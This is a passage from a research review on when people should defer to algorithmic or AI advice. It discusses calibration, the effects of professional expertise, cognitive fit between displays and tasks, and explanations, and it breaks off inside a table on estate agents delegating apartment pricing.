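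The radiology data therefore give only modest support to the claim that experts who know their limits use advice better. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved slightly more. Using advice better would mean accepting the AI's correct predictions and rejecting its mistakes, which Martin didn't test. The analysis also didn't measure resolution, so we don't know whether radiologists who can tell which X-rays they misread gain more than those who can't.

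Radiologists' behaviour may also change as they work with an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked radiologists using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs of real patients. Disagreement between the radiologists and the AI fell sharply after the AI was introduced, then levelled off. The radiologists may have learnt when to trust the AI, or begun to trust it too much.

### How certainty affects the response to advice

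Calibration might matter partly because a person's starting confidence determines how much advice it takes to change her answer. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the way the advice comes about). They had 377 people judge the same 160 faces that Caplin and colleagues used. Participants first gave a probability that the person pictured was over 21. They then saw a model's prediction that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, with no measure of the model's confidence, and could revise their probability.

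People left their first answer unchanged 79 per cent of the time. Their accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.2 per cent, still below the model's 76.3 per cent. Not knowing the model's accuracy doesn't seem to explain their reluctance, because the half who knew it responded to the model in much the same way as the rest.

When the model's prediction contradicted their own, the people who had been most certain changed their estimates the most. Those who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10 per cent or less raised their estimate from an average of 2.5 per cent to 31.8 per cent, while those who started between 40 and 50 per cent moved by only about eight points.

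But even a large shift often doesn't change someone's answer. A person who goes from 2.5 to 32 per cent still thinks the face is probably under 21, whereas one who goes from 45 to 53 per cent has changed their answer. (These are averages, and individuals varied widely.) This would explain why overconfident people gain less from advice. Of two people with equal ability, the overconfident one starts nearer to certainty, so the model may make her less confident without changing her answer. The other will change her answer after a smaller shift, which will usually help if the model is usually right.

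*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same link between certainty and switching. People answered difficult questions, then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting it.

Kovach and colleagues also compared several formulas for how people revise their beliefs. The kind that Agarwal and colleagues applied to radiologists predicts that people who are nearly certain will hardly move, and it fitted poorly. A simpler rule fitted better, in which people don't move if they already agree with the model and otherwise move a little over halfway towards 50 per cent. But this rule can't be the whole explanation, because under it nobody would cross 50 per cent and switch sides, and accuracy couldn't have risen as it did.

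Kovach and colleagues did not test whether better-calibrated people gained more. They found the same broad pattern in people of high and low ability, and in those who were more and less confident in their first answers. About one person in 12 never changed an answer, and these people were no more accurate than the others.

If the benefit depends on starting confidence, modest people should gain from a good model whether or not their modesty is justified. With a poor model, the same readiness to switch would make them less accurate. A skilled loan officer who is right 80 per cent of the time but feels only 55 per cent sure could abandon many good decisions on the advice of a model that is right 65 per cent of the time.

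## Does professional experience teach people when to defer?

Experience can make people better at their work without making them better at deciding when to rely on a model. The radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI had years of practice, yet on average its predictions didn't make them more accurate.

A loan officer with 15 years' experience is probably more skilled at judging applicants than a trainee is. She may also have gained meta-knowledge by learning which applicants she tends to misjudge, and her attitude may have changed so that she is less willing to take advice. Because she is more skilled, she makes fewer mistakes for an algorithm to correct, and her meta-knowledge helps her find the ones that remain. Reluctance to take advice makes her reject the algorithm's answers whether or not her own are better.

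Most studies of experts record only how often the experts overrode a model and whether they were right to. Unless researchers also ask how sure the experts were, they can't distinguish overconfidence from reluctance to defer.

### What experts can add

Experts often know things that a model leaves out. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings. In all five, a combination of manager and model beat either alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09 above the better of the two, a 16 per cent improvement.

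Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule of thumb that gives manager and model equal weight. To see why such a crude rule can work, suppose that both forecasts have the same error variance, σ², and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of the two then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the manager and the model are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates removes a quarter of the error variance. At the same correlation, averaging still beats the model alone as long as the manager's typical error is less than about 1.3 times the model's.

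But the managers in this research supplied only their forecasts. *Managerial Judgment and Forecast Combination* describes an approach in which a data-based method then combines the forecasts. A manager whose forecast always gets half the weight doesn't need to know when it is good. The result is strong evidence that experienced people have something to contribute, but it doesn't show whether they would have known when to trust themselves.

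Expertise can also help people make sense of a model's output. Allen and Choudhury's *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* describes an earlier experiment in which people new to patents used a machine-learning tool to search for existing inventions similar to a new one. Only those who also had access to the knowledge of expert patent examiners could interpret the tool's suggestions correctly and use them. The examiners contributed knowledge of patents, including important information that the tool had missed, so this too is evidence about skill.

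### Does training improve self-knowledge?

Fügener and colleagues doubted that expertise would help people delegate, which was one reason they tested ordinary people on everyday photographs. They wrote that training seems to increase meta-knowledge very little, and that trained experts could even have less than inexperienced people. They cite one paper for each claim, but neither paper is good evidence about whether a professional can tell which cases to hand over.

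The first is a 2008 paper by the psychologists Patrik Hansson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman on how short-term memory and experience of a task affect overconfidence. It followed up a puzzle from their 2003 paper, *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. People are often fairly realistic when they judge the probability that something is true, but extremely overconfident when they give a range that they are, say, 90 per cent sure contains the right answer.

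In 2008 the three psychologists found that practice quickly reduced overconfidence in probabilities but hardly changed it in ranges. So "only minimally" is fair for ranges but not for probabilities, and an officer deciding whether to delegate a file needs something much closer to a probability. The participants also practised a laboratory task, which is very different from working in a profession for years. Overconfidence concerns calibration, so the finding doesn't show whether practice helps people identify which of their judgements are wrong.

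For the second claim, Fügener and colleagues cite *Does Physician's Training Induce Overconfidence That Hampers Disclosing Errors?* (Brezis, Orkin-Bedolach and colleagues, 2016), a survey of medical students and physicians at three university medical centres. Participants read about a girl with a urinary infection and a penicillin allergy, and rated their confidence in each step of her diagnosis and treatment. The girl in the story then had a severe allergic reaction after receiving a cephalosporin, a related antibiotic. The researchers asked participants how willing they would be to admit that an error might have occurred.

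This survey asked about confidence, but a single case can't show how often a doctor is right, or therefore whether her confidence is too high. Most people with a penicillin allergy can take cephalosporins safely, so a doctor might have had good reason to feel confident and been unlucky. Willingness to admit an error also depends on things like fear of blame, which affects physicians more than students.

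A better test of professional experience is *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), who asked IT professionals and university students to estimate ranges for the answers to questions about the IT industry and the students' university. On the subject they knew, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. These two effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices. The estate agents in *Knowing (Not) to Know* greatly overestimated how well they could price apartments, which also suggests that working in a field doesn't guarantee good calibration.

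### Forecasters who ignored advice

In the fourth of their experiments, Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 people from Mechanical Turk. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events:

- Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016
- a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016
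- Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017.

They then saw advice, labelled as coming either from an algorithm or from other people, and could revise their answers.

The lay people gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the roughly 30 per cent typical in such studies. Since they also discounted human advice, they seem to have been reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms in particular. Logg and colleagues point to a similar finding in law, where experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did.

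The professionals' reluctance seems to have made them less accurate. They did about as well as the lay people when the advice came from humans, but worse than them when it came from an algorithm.

This second finding rests on only three events, and the advice about them was of mixed accuracy. The advice gave Tesla a 20 per cent chance of reaching its target, which it missed. It gave Britain's departure notice a 54 per cent chance and the cyber sanctions a 12 per cent chance, and both happened, the sanctions on 29 December 2016. The advice averages 0.68 on the version of the Brier score that Logg and colleagues used, which runs from 0 to 2, with lower scores being better. Answering "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.50. If the sanctions had come three days later, the advice would have scored much better. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that professionals take less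 advice than that they are wrong to do so.

The two groups differed in more than experience. The professionals were older and nearly all men, and had a chance of winning an iPad, while the lay people had a chance of winning $10. The professionals made forecasts only moderately often, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), compared with 2.3 for the lay people.

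Overconfidence could explain why the professionals changed their first answers so little, but Logg and colleagues reported no confidence ratings for this experiment, so we can only guess at the reason.

### Why a moderate amount of experience might be best

Allen and Choudhury tried to reconcile the evidence that experts have more to add with the evidence that they take less advice. They argue that experience has two opposing effects on how well people work with an algorithm. Experience makes people better at judging the algorithm's suggestions, but the gain shrinks with each further year. It also makes them more averse to following the suggestions, and this effect is strongest among experts.

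Suppose that a worker's growing ability adds 20 points to her performance with the algorithm in her first three years, and half as much in each further three years as in the last, while her growing aversion to the algorithm takes away six points every three years. She gains 14 points in the first three years and four in the next three, then loses one point in the third period and 3.5 in the fourth. Her performance with the algorithm peaks after six years, although her ability keeps growing. The argument requires aversion to keep growing after ability has nearly levelled off. If aversion levelled off sooner, the most experienced people could still do best.

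To test this, Allen and Choudhury used an experiment at a large Indian technology company, where IT support staff resolve "tickets", or requests for help with problems such as lost passwords or faulty servers. The company had about 7,000 sets of instructions for fixing common problems, and finding the right set could take half an hour. Its new tool compared the text of a ticket with these instructions and listed the most likely matches. The worker chose one, checked details such as the server address, and let the tool carry out the instructions. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90 per cent of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

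The 153 participants had up to 15 years of experience. Each had four hours to resolve eight tickets, usually four problems that came up once for the tool and once for the old manual system, in random order. Comparing each person's results with and without the tool takes account of differences in general competence. Overall, people resolved 70 per cent of tickets with the tool and 68 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The average concealed large differences by experience:

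| Years of experience | People | Effect of the tool, all tickets | Effect of the tool, first encounters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 45 | −21.2 | −29.4 |
| 4 to 6 | 44 | +16.2 | −0.6 |
| 7 to 9 | 26 | +19.8 | +21.1 |
| 10 or more | 38 | −5.1 | +4.8 |

The effects are in percentage points of tickets resolved. The last column excludes problems the person had already seen, in case that made them easier to solve. It only partly confirms Allen and Choudhury's result, although they say it confirms it. The gain for people with four to six years of experience disappears, which leaves the 26 people with seven to nine years as the only group that clearly benefited. In both columns, the most experienced group did about equally well with and without the tool.

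Harder tickets went to more senior staff, which might have distorted the comparison. But the same rise and fall appeared among the middle grade of employees alone, who all drew tickets from one pool. "Highly experienced" is relative here, since everyone was aged between 23 and 35.

### Aversion, caution or blame?

People at both ends of the range did poorly with the tool because they rejected correct suggestions. Across all participants, people rejected a correct first suggestion on 14.2 per cent of tickets and corrected a wrong one on 3.6 per cent. They ended up with the right instructions for 79.6 per cent of tickets, but would have had them for 90.2 per cent if they had always accepted the first suggestion.

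In about four-fifths of the harmful rejections, the worker chose none of the suggestions and "released" the ticket for someone to resolve manually later. The experiment counted released tickets as unresolved, but in the company's ordinary work, releasing a ticket would have meant a delay, which is usually better than running the wrong instructions on a live server. Some of the apparent poor judgement may therefore have been caution.

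Allen and Choudhury attribute the novices' rejections to lack of ability and the veterans' to aversion. They had no direct measure of either, so they looked at which tickets people released. The tickets novices released took other staff of the same grade about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones novices attempted, while the tickets veterans released took no longer than the rest. Among the tickets people attempted, success with the tool rose steadily with experience, although this trend fell just short of statistical significance in the strictest analysis.

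The novices seem to have had some idea of their limits, since they gave up on the harder problems. Fügener and colleagues' rule would have had them leave those problems to the tool, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell whether its suggestion was right and thought that undoing a mistake would be more work than starting by hand. They also didn't know how accurate the tool was or how their own accuracy compared. Being told that the tool was right nine times in ten would probably have helped them more than better self-knowledge.

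In interviews, the veterans gave two reasons for releasing tickets. They believed they understood better than the tool how one system affected another, and they felt responsible for what would happen if a key server went down. One said that an inexperienced employee "will never think like that". Allen and Choudhury note that other researchers have found the same among radiologists, who ignore an algorithm's advice when they are accountable for the diagnosis and can't examine the algorithm's reasoning.

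The first reason might be overconfidence, but the second doesn't require people to misjudge themselves. Suppose running the wrong instructions costs more than ten times as much as resolving the ticket by hand. Then someone who knows the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, but can't tell whether it is right this time, should release the ticket. A veteran who knows how expensive an outage can be may be making that calculation. The experiment can't show whether her calculation is correct, because it didn't measure confidence or the cost of mistakes.

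Experience may also build less ability in some fields than in others. Allen and Choudhury suggest that people learn little from doing the work when it is hard to see what caused an outcome, as in geopolitical forecasting, and that their aversion to algorithms soon outweighs any ability they gain. That might be why the professionals studied by Logg and colleagues did badly with advice, while IT workers with several years' experience did well. An IT worker finds out within minutes whether a server is running again. A loan officer is in between, because she eventually learns which borrowers repaid but never what the applicants she turned down would have done.

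### Tutors who overrode correct suggestions

More recent work has found the same reluctance when the advice comes from a language model. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, an online recruitment service, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and mentions the student's effort, unlike "good job". After a short course on effective praise, everyone judged 20 responses without help and 80 with suggestions from GPT-4, some of which came with explanations. The researchers arranged for 80 per cent of the suggestions to be right.

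These are the results without help and with a bare suggestion:

| | Tutors, alone | Tutors, with AI | Lay people, alone | Lay people, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Wrong where the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

Chen and colleagues call the second row underreliance and the third overreliance. But people working alone also made many of these mistakes, so the AI's effect is the change from one column to the next. Its correct suggestions removed about 18 per cent of the tutors' errors and 40 per cent of the lay people's. Its wrong suggestions spoiled about 30 per cent of the answers that tutors would have got right and 47 per cent of those that lay people would have. The tutors were harder to sway with either kind of suggestion, and there is no sign that they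 were better at telling the two apart. Since most suggestions were correct, being harder to sway was a disadvantage.

The evidence that the tutors gained less from the AI is weak, because the difference between the two groups' gains across all conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Only the differences in particular kinds of error were clear, and these were smaller when the AI gave its reasons in a paragraph.

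It is also doubtful whether the tutors were experts at this task. They were slightly less accurate than the lay people when working alone, and their average age was 22, so few can have had long careers. The course may have taught the lay people everything the tutors knew. If so, the study compares people of equal skill, some of whom regard themselves as professionals. Overconfidence would then be an easy explanation for the tutors' resistance. Chen and colleagues suggest scepticism or the tutors' confidence in their own expertise, but they didn't ask anyone how confident they were, so they too inferred the tutors' view of themselves from their overrides.

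### College advisers who knew more than the algorithm

Experts at work can often find out more than the model knows, whereas in laboratory tasks they usually see the same material as the model. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University, where an algorithm estimated how much support each student was likely to need. In a randomised trial that began with the students who entered in 2016, 520 students had specially trained advisers who used these alerts, reviewed degree plans regularly and contacted students early. Another 517 had ordinary advising. After four years, the first group's grade point average was 0.16 points higher, and after six years its graduation rate was 7 per cent higher.

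The trial compared two whole programmes, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the advisers' judgement. To look for that, the researchers analysed records of 5,269 meetings, in which advisers noted which of 20 kinds of help they had given, such as correcting a student's timetable or suggesting career counselling. They compared students who looked alike in the university's data. If advisers had chosen among these students at random and the help had made no difference, receiving help would not be linked to how students did later. Five kinds of help were linked to students' grades or to whether they stayed enrolled.

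Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three of the advisers' interventions were "plausibly" targeted using information that the algorithm lacked. The word "plausibly" is important because a link between help and outcomes could also appear if advisers gave help at random and it benefited every student equally, or if they recognised who was going to struggle but their help had no effect. The researchers prove that records of this kind can't establish expert targeting. Some of the links could also be due to chance, since testing 20 kinds of help at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive for each outcome.

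The advisers' written comments make it more likely that their knowledge mattered. The advisers mentioned money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans, which a student may tell an adviser but which seldom appear in a university's records. Like Blattberg and Hoch's managers, they had information to add to the algorithm's predictions.

The researchers couldn't test whether the advisers knew when to trust themselves over the algorithm. They had no measure of the advisers' confidence, and the trial's old risk predictions were no longer available, so they couldn't tell when an adviser had disagreed with the algorithm or which of the two had been right.

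## What is cognitive fit, and what have its experiments found?

Cognitive fit is a match between how information is presented and the kind of thinking a task needs. Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed the theory in 1991 to explain why some experiments had favoured graphs and others tables. It suggests that a mismatch can also lead people to decide badly. A loan officer may know her own limits and be willing to use a model, yet still misjudge an applicant because her screen shows the figures in a form that doesn't suit the task.

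Researchers have since also used "fit" to mean a match between a model's explanation and its user's own reasoning, or a match between a person and a model in which each does the work it does best. A display fits a task, or an explanation fits a user, when the two are alike, but a person and a model suit each other best when they differ, because if they reasoned identically they would make the same mistakes. Evidence that one kind of fit helps is therefore not evidence that the others do.

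### Matching a display to a task

Suppose the loan officer has a year of an applicant's bank records. She may want to know how much he deposited in April, or which month had the widest gap between his deposits and withdrawals. In Vessey's theory, the first task is symbolic, because she needs a precise value, and the second is spatial, because she needs to see how the values relate. Tables suit symbolic tasks and graphs suit spatial ones.

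Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen (1998), in *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach*, describe the reasoning behind this rule, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The officer forms a mental picture of the problem, based partly on the display and partly on the task.
2. The display affects how she takes in the data. She reads a table value by value, but sees the shape of a graph at a glance.
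3. If the task needs the same kind of thinking, she can use what she has taken in as it is.
4. If it doesn't, she has to translate. To get April's deposits from a graph, she must judge the height of a bar against the axis. To find the widest gap from a table, she must do 12 subtractions and remember the largest.
5. Translating takes time and creates opportunities for mistakes.

With a matching display, in Vessey's words as quoted by TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*, "There will be no need to transform the mental representation".

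The officer can still solve the problem with the wrong display. But people trade accuracy against effort, and Christiaens and colleagues cite research showing that they often ignore information they would have to convert. An officer with only a table might therefore decide without looking for the widest gap.

### The first experiment

Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the theory on 128 MBA students, who answered questions about deposits and withdrawals over a year. The symbolic task was to report particular amounts, and the spatial task was to find the month with the greatest difference between deposits and withdrawals, according to a review of research on how people use charts and maps (Padilla and colleagues, 2018, *Decision making with visualizations*).

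Students did markedly better on symbolic tasks when the display matched the task. Vessey and Galletta also found that matching people's problem-solving skills to the display and the task helped, but the extra benefit was small compared with matching the display to the task. They concluded that designers should study the tasks people do instead of trying to satisfy individual managers' wishes.

The display also influenced how students pictured the problem more than their understanding of the task did. A bad display is therefore harder to overcome, because people tend to think in its terms.

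Later research extended the theory to other displays. Dennis and Carte (1998), in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, compared maps with tables. People with maps were faster and more accurate when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. When it didn't, they were still faster but less accurate. The theory would predict this if people with maps relied on what they could see instead of working out the exact figures.

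### Does a good fit save effort?

According to the theory, a display that matches the task improves decisions by reducing mental effort. More than 50 papers had used the theory by 2018, but few researchers had measured effort. *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort* (Bačić and Henry, 2018) measured it in 68 people and found that fit affected effort only on the more complex tasks. Effort affected how long people took but not how accurate they were.

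An experiment by Zhu and Watts, which Padilla and colleagues describe, gives the theory better support. People looked at a diagram of a social network and chose two members whose removal would disconnect as many others as possible. People with less working memory were slower than those with more when the diagram didn't suit the task, but just as fast when it did. We should expect this result if a poor display forces people to hold and rearrange information in their heads.

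*Are all pictures worth 1,000 words?* (Granitto, 2022) compared types of graph on accounting tasks. Line graphs made people better at spotting the cases they were looking for, while bar graphs made them better at ruling out other cases and more accurate overall. On a task about the parts of a whole, pie charts and stacked columns worked equally well. The study found no evidence that mental load explained the differences in performance.

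The theory is also little help in choosing between two graphs, because its categories of displays and tasks are broad. Padilla and colleagues say that beyond these categories it isn't clear how to predict whether a display and a task will match.

Real decisions can be hard to classify even as broadly symbolic or spatial. Christiaens and colleagues tried to classify about 15 kinds of decision in the quality control laboratories of a chemical company. They classed reading or comparing individual values as symbolic, and reading or comparing trends as spatial. This was harder than they expected, partly because complex decisions involve several of these tasks at once. Their categories also don't neatly match those of the original experiment, which counted finding the month with the widest gap as spatial. Someone could do that by comparing individual values, which Christiaens and colleagues class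 as symbolic.

A loan decision would be just as hard to classify. The officer has to check whether the applicant's debts exceed a limit, which is a symbolic task, and whether his income is falling, which is a spatial one. She probably needs both a table and a graph, and she can't use the theory to decide how much weight to give each.

### Expertise and the size of a model

Vessey's theory originally treated all users alike. In 2004, researchers tested this assumption by giving a complex task with several criteria to two groups with different levels of expertise. They varied the display and the type of task, and found that expertise significantly changed the effect of cognitive fit.

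Other research on experts is inconsistent. Padilla and colleagues cite one study in which students' decisions and spatial abilities improved during a one-semester course on geographic information, and others in which experts did no better than novices or misread the kinds of chart they used at work.

*Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version of the theory by Huysmans and colleagues, in which differences between users affect how much fit matters, and a model's size affects performance regardless of its format. Keller and colleagues' own experiment shows how important size can be.

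They asked 186 people, few of whom had any military experience, to play a soldier guarding a checkpoint. Participants watched videos of approaching vehicles and used a simple model to classify each one as civilian or hostile. The model had three inputs: whether there was more than one person in the vehicle, whether it slowed down, and whether there were other signs of a threat. Each participant learnt it in one of three forms:

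- a small decision tree, which let them stop as soon as they had an answer (a vehicle with several people in it was civilian, whatever else it did)
- a full decision tree, which always took them through all three inputs
- a table listing the risk for all eight combinations of inputs.

All three forms gave the same answer for every vehicle, so any difference in performance came from the presentation.

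| | Small tree | Full tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate in applying the model | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Median time spent reading feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Recalled the model perfectly afterwards | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

Classifying a single vehicle is a symbolic task under Keller and colleagues' definition, so Vessey's theory implies that the table should work better. But people with the table made clearly more errors than people with the small tree. They also made slightly more errors than people with the full tree, though that difference could easily be chance. The amount people had to learn seems to have mattered more than whether it came as a tree or a table.

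These are errors in following the model, not in identifying attackers, so someone who applied the model perfectly would still have been wrong about any vehicle it got wrong. The small tree makes a model easier to use, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also helps people recognise when to overrule the model.

### Does the best display depend on the information?

Samuel, Kashyap and colleagues (2022) argue that the best display for a task can change with the quality of the information. They call their version of the theory adaptive cognitive fit and propose that AI should choose the display as conditions change.

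They had 85 students trade a single stock in a simulated market, with one trading day compressed into 15 minutes. Some students read clear news about the company and others read ambiguous news. To estimate the closing price, they used either a valuation model that gave a definite answer or one that gave several possible values with probabilities. These were their average trading profits:

| | Definite values | Probabilities |
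|---|---|---|
| Clear news | 8.19 | 7.39 |
| Ambiguous news | −0.72 | 5.13 |

When the news was ambiguous, students whose model used probabilities made more money than those whose model used definite values (p = 0.03). Results in the second group varied enormously, so some must have lost a lot. Working with a single price may have led them to bet heavily on one reading of the news.

Samuel and colleagues conclude that the best display depends on the information, but their results don't quite show this. With clear news, the definite values came out ahead by only 0.80, which could easily be chance given how much profits varied between students. The results also fit a simpler rule of always showing probabilities, which would help when the news was ambiguous and do little or no harm when it was clear.

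For the AI part of the research, which involved no people, the researchers generated 4,000 artificial profits, 1,000 for each of the four conditions, and had a clustering algorithm sort them into groups. The algorithm put 98.6 per cent of the profits in the right group. The students' real profits overlapped far too much for any algorithm to do this, so the artificial ones must have been much more separated. To test whether AI can improve cognitive fit, researchers would have to let it choose displays for some people and compare their decisions with those of people who had a fixed display.

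### Designing support around a forecaster's weaknesses

A designer can also try to fit a decision aid to the person using it. Hoch and Schkade (1996) argued in *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems* that decision aids should build on people's strengths and compensate for their weaknesses. They found that forecasters often search their experience for a similar situation and then adjust its outcome slightly. A grocery manager planning a promotion might recall last summer's offer on the same product and expect slightly higher sales this time.

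This works reasonably well when outcomes are predictable, and badly when they aren't. To see why, suppose that sales in similar promotions vary around an average with a variance of σ², purely by luck. A manager who knew the average would have an error variance of σ². One who copies a single past promotion adds its luck to the luck of the new one, so the error variance is 2σ². With k past promotions to average, it would be

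σ²(1 + 1/k)

or 1.1σ² for ten promotions. If sales are predictable, σ² is small and doubling it does little harm. If they are mostly luck, copying one memorable case is a serious mistake.

Hoch and Schkade gave people both a simple linear model and a database of past cases, and forecasts improved significantly. The database helped people find similar cases, which they already tended to look for, and the model made up for their weakness in combining many cases. A loan officer who remembers one farmer who defaulted could likewise benefit from a model based on hundreds of farmers.

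For this kind of fit, the designer identifies weaknesses that forecasters generally have and builds the aid to account for them, so users do not need to know their own weaknesses.

### What should forecasters see if a model will use their forecasts?

In *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products*, Seifert, Siemsen and colleagues (2015) asked what information people should have when their judgement will be combined with a statistical model. They studied 92 managers in Germany and Britain whose job was to find and develop musicians. Each made 40 forecasts of where new pop singles would enter the Top 100, two or three weeks before the singles charted.

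The researchers distinguished historical data, such as the chart positions of an artist's earlier records, from contextual data, such as radio play, reviews and spending on promotion. They then split each manager's accuracy into two parts with a standard formula:

r = G·R₁·R₂ + U·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

Here r is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the results. R₁ measures how well a linear model of the data predicts the results, and R₂ measures how well another linear model predicts the manager's forecasts. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and U is the correlation between their errors.

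The first part of the formula is the accuracy a manager achieves by weighing the data much as a good statistical model would. The second is the accuracy he adds, perhaps by noticing an unusual combination of facts. For example, if R₁ and R₂ are both 0.8, G is 0.9 and U is 0.3, the first part is about 0.58 and the second about 0.11. A company that already has the model gains little from the first part, so the second should matter most to it.

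Without historical data, the managers accounted for 14 per cent of the variation that the linear model had missed, but with historical data they accounted for only 7 per cent. Contextual data helped them to account for more of it, especially when they had no historical data. But contextual data also made them worse at weighing the evidence as the model did, especially when they had historical data too.

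The managers' forecasts were nevertheless most accurate when they had both kinds of data. The table shows the average error in chart positions:

| Single | Data available | Managers | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New artist, little promotion | Neither | 23.6 | 23.7 |
| Established artist, little promotion | Historical | 19.1 | 15.9 |
| New artist, heavy promotion | Contextual | 17.2 | 18.6 |
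| Established artist, heavy promotion | Both | 12.8 | 11.0 |

Seifert and colleagues therefore recommend showing managers all the data if they forecast alone, but only contextual data if a model will handle the historical patterns. Hiding the chart history would also reduce the overlap between what the manager and the model know. In Amin and colleagues' theory, this overlap makes combining opinions risky.

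But the four conditions involved different kinds of singles, because the researchers didn't withhold any data. As the table shows, managers had no historical data when the artist was new and no contextual data when the single had received little promotion. New artists may leave more for an expert to notice. Seifert and colleagues' own tests suggest this. They looked for non-linear patterns in what the model had missed and found them in every condition except the one with both kinds of data. Managers may have added little there because there was little left to find, rather than because the chart history distracted them.

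The managers could also hear a 30-second clip of each song, which the linear model didn't use. Some of what they added may have come from this extra information, as with the college advisers who knew about students' money troubles. To test the recommendation properly, researchers would have to hide established artists' chart histories from some managers at random, combine each manager's forecasts with the model's, and see which group's combined forecasts were more accurate.

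### Explanations that match the user's reasoning

When a model explains its answer, fit can mean that the explanation resembles the reasoning its user would have given. Giboney and colleagues (2015) tested whether people using software that helps detect lies were more willing to accept its recommendations when its explanations matched their own reasoning. Bačić and Henry include the paper among influential research on cognitive fit.

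Accepting an algorithm's answers more often can make a person's decisions better or worse. Suppose a border guard and a lie-detection program disagree about 40 travellers, and exactly one of them is right each time. At first the guard accepts the program's answer in half of these cases, regardless of whether it is right, and ends up correct about 20 travellers. Explanations that match his reasoning then raise his acceptance to three-quarters, still regardless of whether the program is right. If the program is right about 24 of the 40, he will now be correct about 22. If it is right about only 16, he will be correct about 18.

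An explanation can improve accuracy regardless of the program's quality only if it makes the guard more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Familiar reasoning may not do that, because it can lead to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one. A guard who believes that liars avoid eye contact will find a program convincing when it gives that reason, even if the belief is false.

Matching explanations may also encourage correlation neglect by making agreement seem more reassuring than it should be. A model whose logic differs from a person's own can reduce overconfidence, and a close match might remove that benefit.

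An explanation in a familiar form might still help if it makes the program's reasoning easier to check. This would be closer to Vessey's original theory, in which users benefit because they don't have to translate the information into another form. To separate the two effects, researchers could match the form of each explanation to the user, vary whether its reasons are sound, and count how often people reject the unsound ones.

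### Is there a link with meta-knowledge?

Vessey and Galletta came closest to meta-knowledge when they found that many students had insight into which kinds of display suit which tasks. But someone can know that graphs show trends well without knowing whether her own reading of a trend is right.

People also don't always choose the display that helps them most. The students Vessey and Galletta tested preferred tables to graphs overall. In research that Padilla and colleagues review, people judging terrorist threats tended to choose familiar, map-like views over ones that suited the task better. Training in cognitive fit made them more likely to choose well. Novices in another study preferred realistic maps that slowed them down and drew their attention to irrelevant details, and professional meteorologists had the same preference.

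Cognitive fit may also affect how well people judge their own answers. People tend to feel surer of an answer that comes quickly, and a matching display helps them answer faster. If it doesn't also make them more accurate, they may become overconfident. Bačić and Henry's results make this plausible, since effort affected their participants' speed but not their accuracy. A matching display could equally improve self-knowledge, by leaving people more attention for noticing inconsistencies.

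Both suggestions are inferences from separate lines of research, not experimental findings. The data to test something similar may already exist, because Seifert and colleagues asked the music managers how confident they were in their forecasts but left the answers out of their analysis. A more direct test would give people the same cases in matching and mismatched displays, ask how sure they were of each answer, and compare calibration and resolution between the two kinds of display.

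## Does seeing how a model reasons help people judge their own ability?

Seeing a summary of a model's general logic can help people judge their own ability more accurately, mainly by making overconfident people less sure. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals who saw such a summary also delegated better. But when people see a model's reasons for a particular answer, they often just agree with the answer more, even when it is wrong.

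### Estate agents and the AI's logic

In the first experiment, 149 German real estate agents each priced four apartments, using eight facts such as living space and year of construction. They could delegate any apartment to an AI that used the same facts. A price counted as correct if it was within 10 per cent of the listing price, and the ten agents with the most correct prices won a €50 bonus.

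Before starting, a randomly chosen group of participants saw plots of how each fact affected the AI's prices on average. One plot showed that the AI priced very old and very new buildings higher than otherwise similar ones from the 1960s. All participants then estimated how often they would be right.

| | Without plots | With plots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy agents expected | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
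| Overconfidence (points) | 43.3 | 29.3 |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
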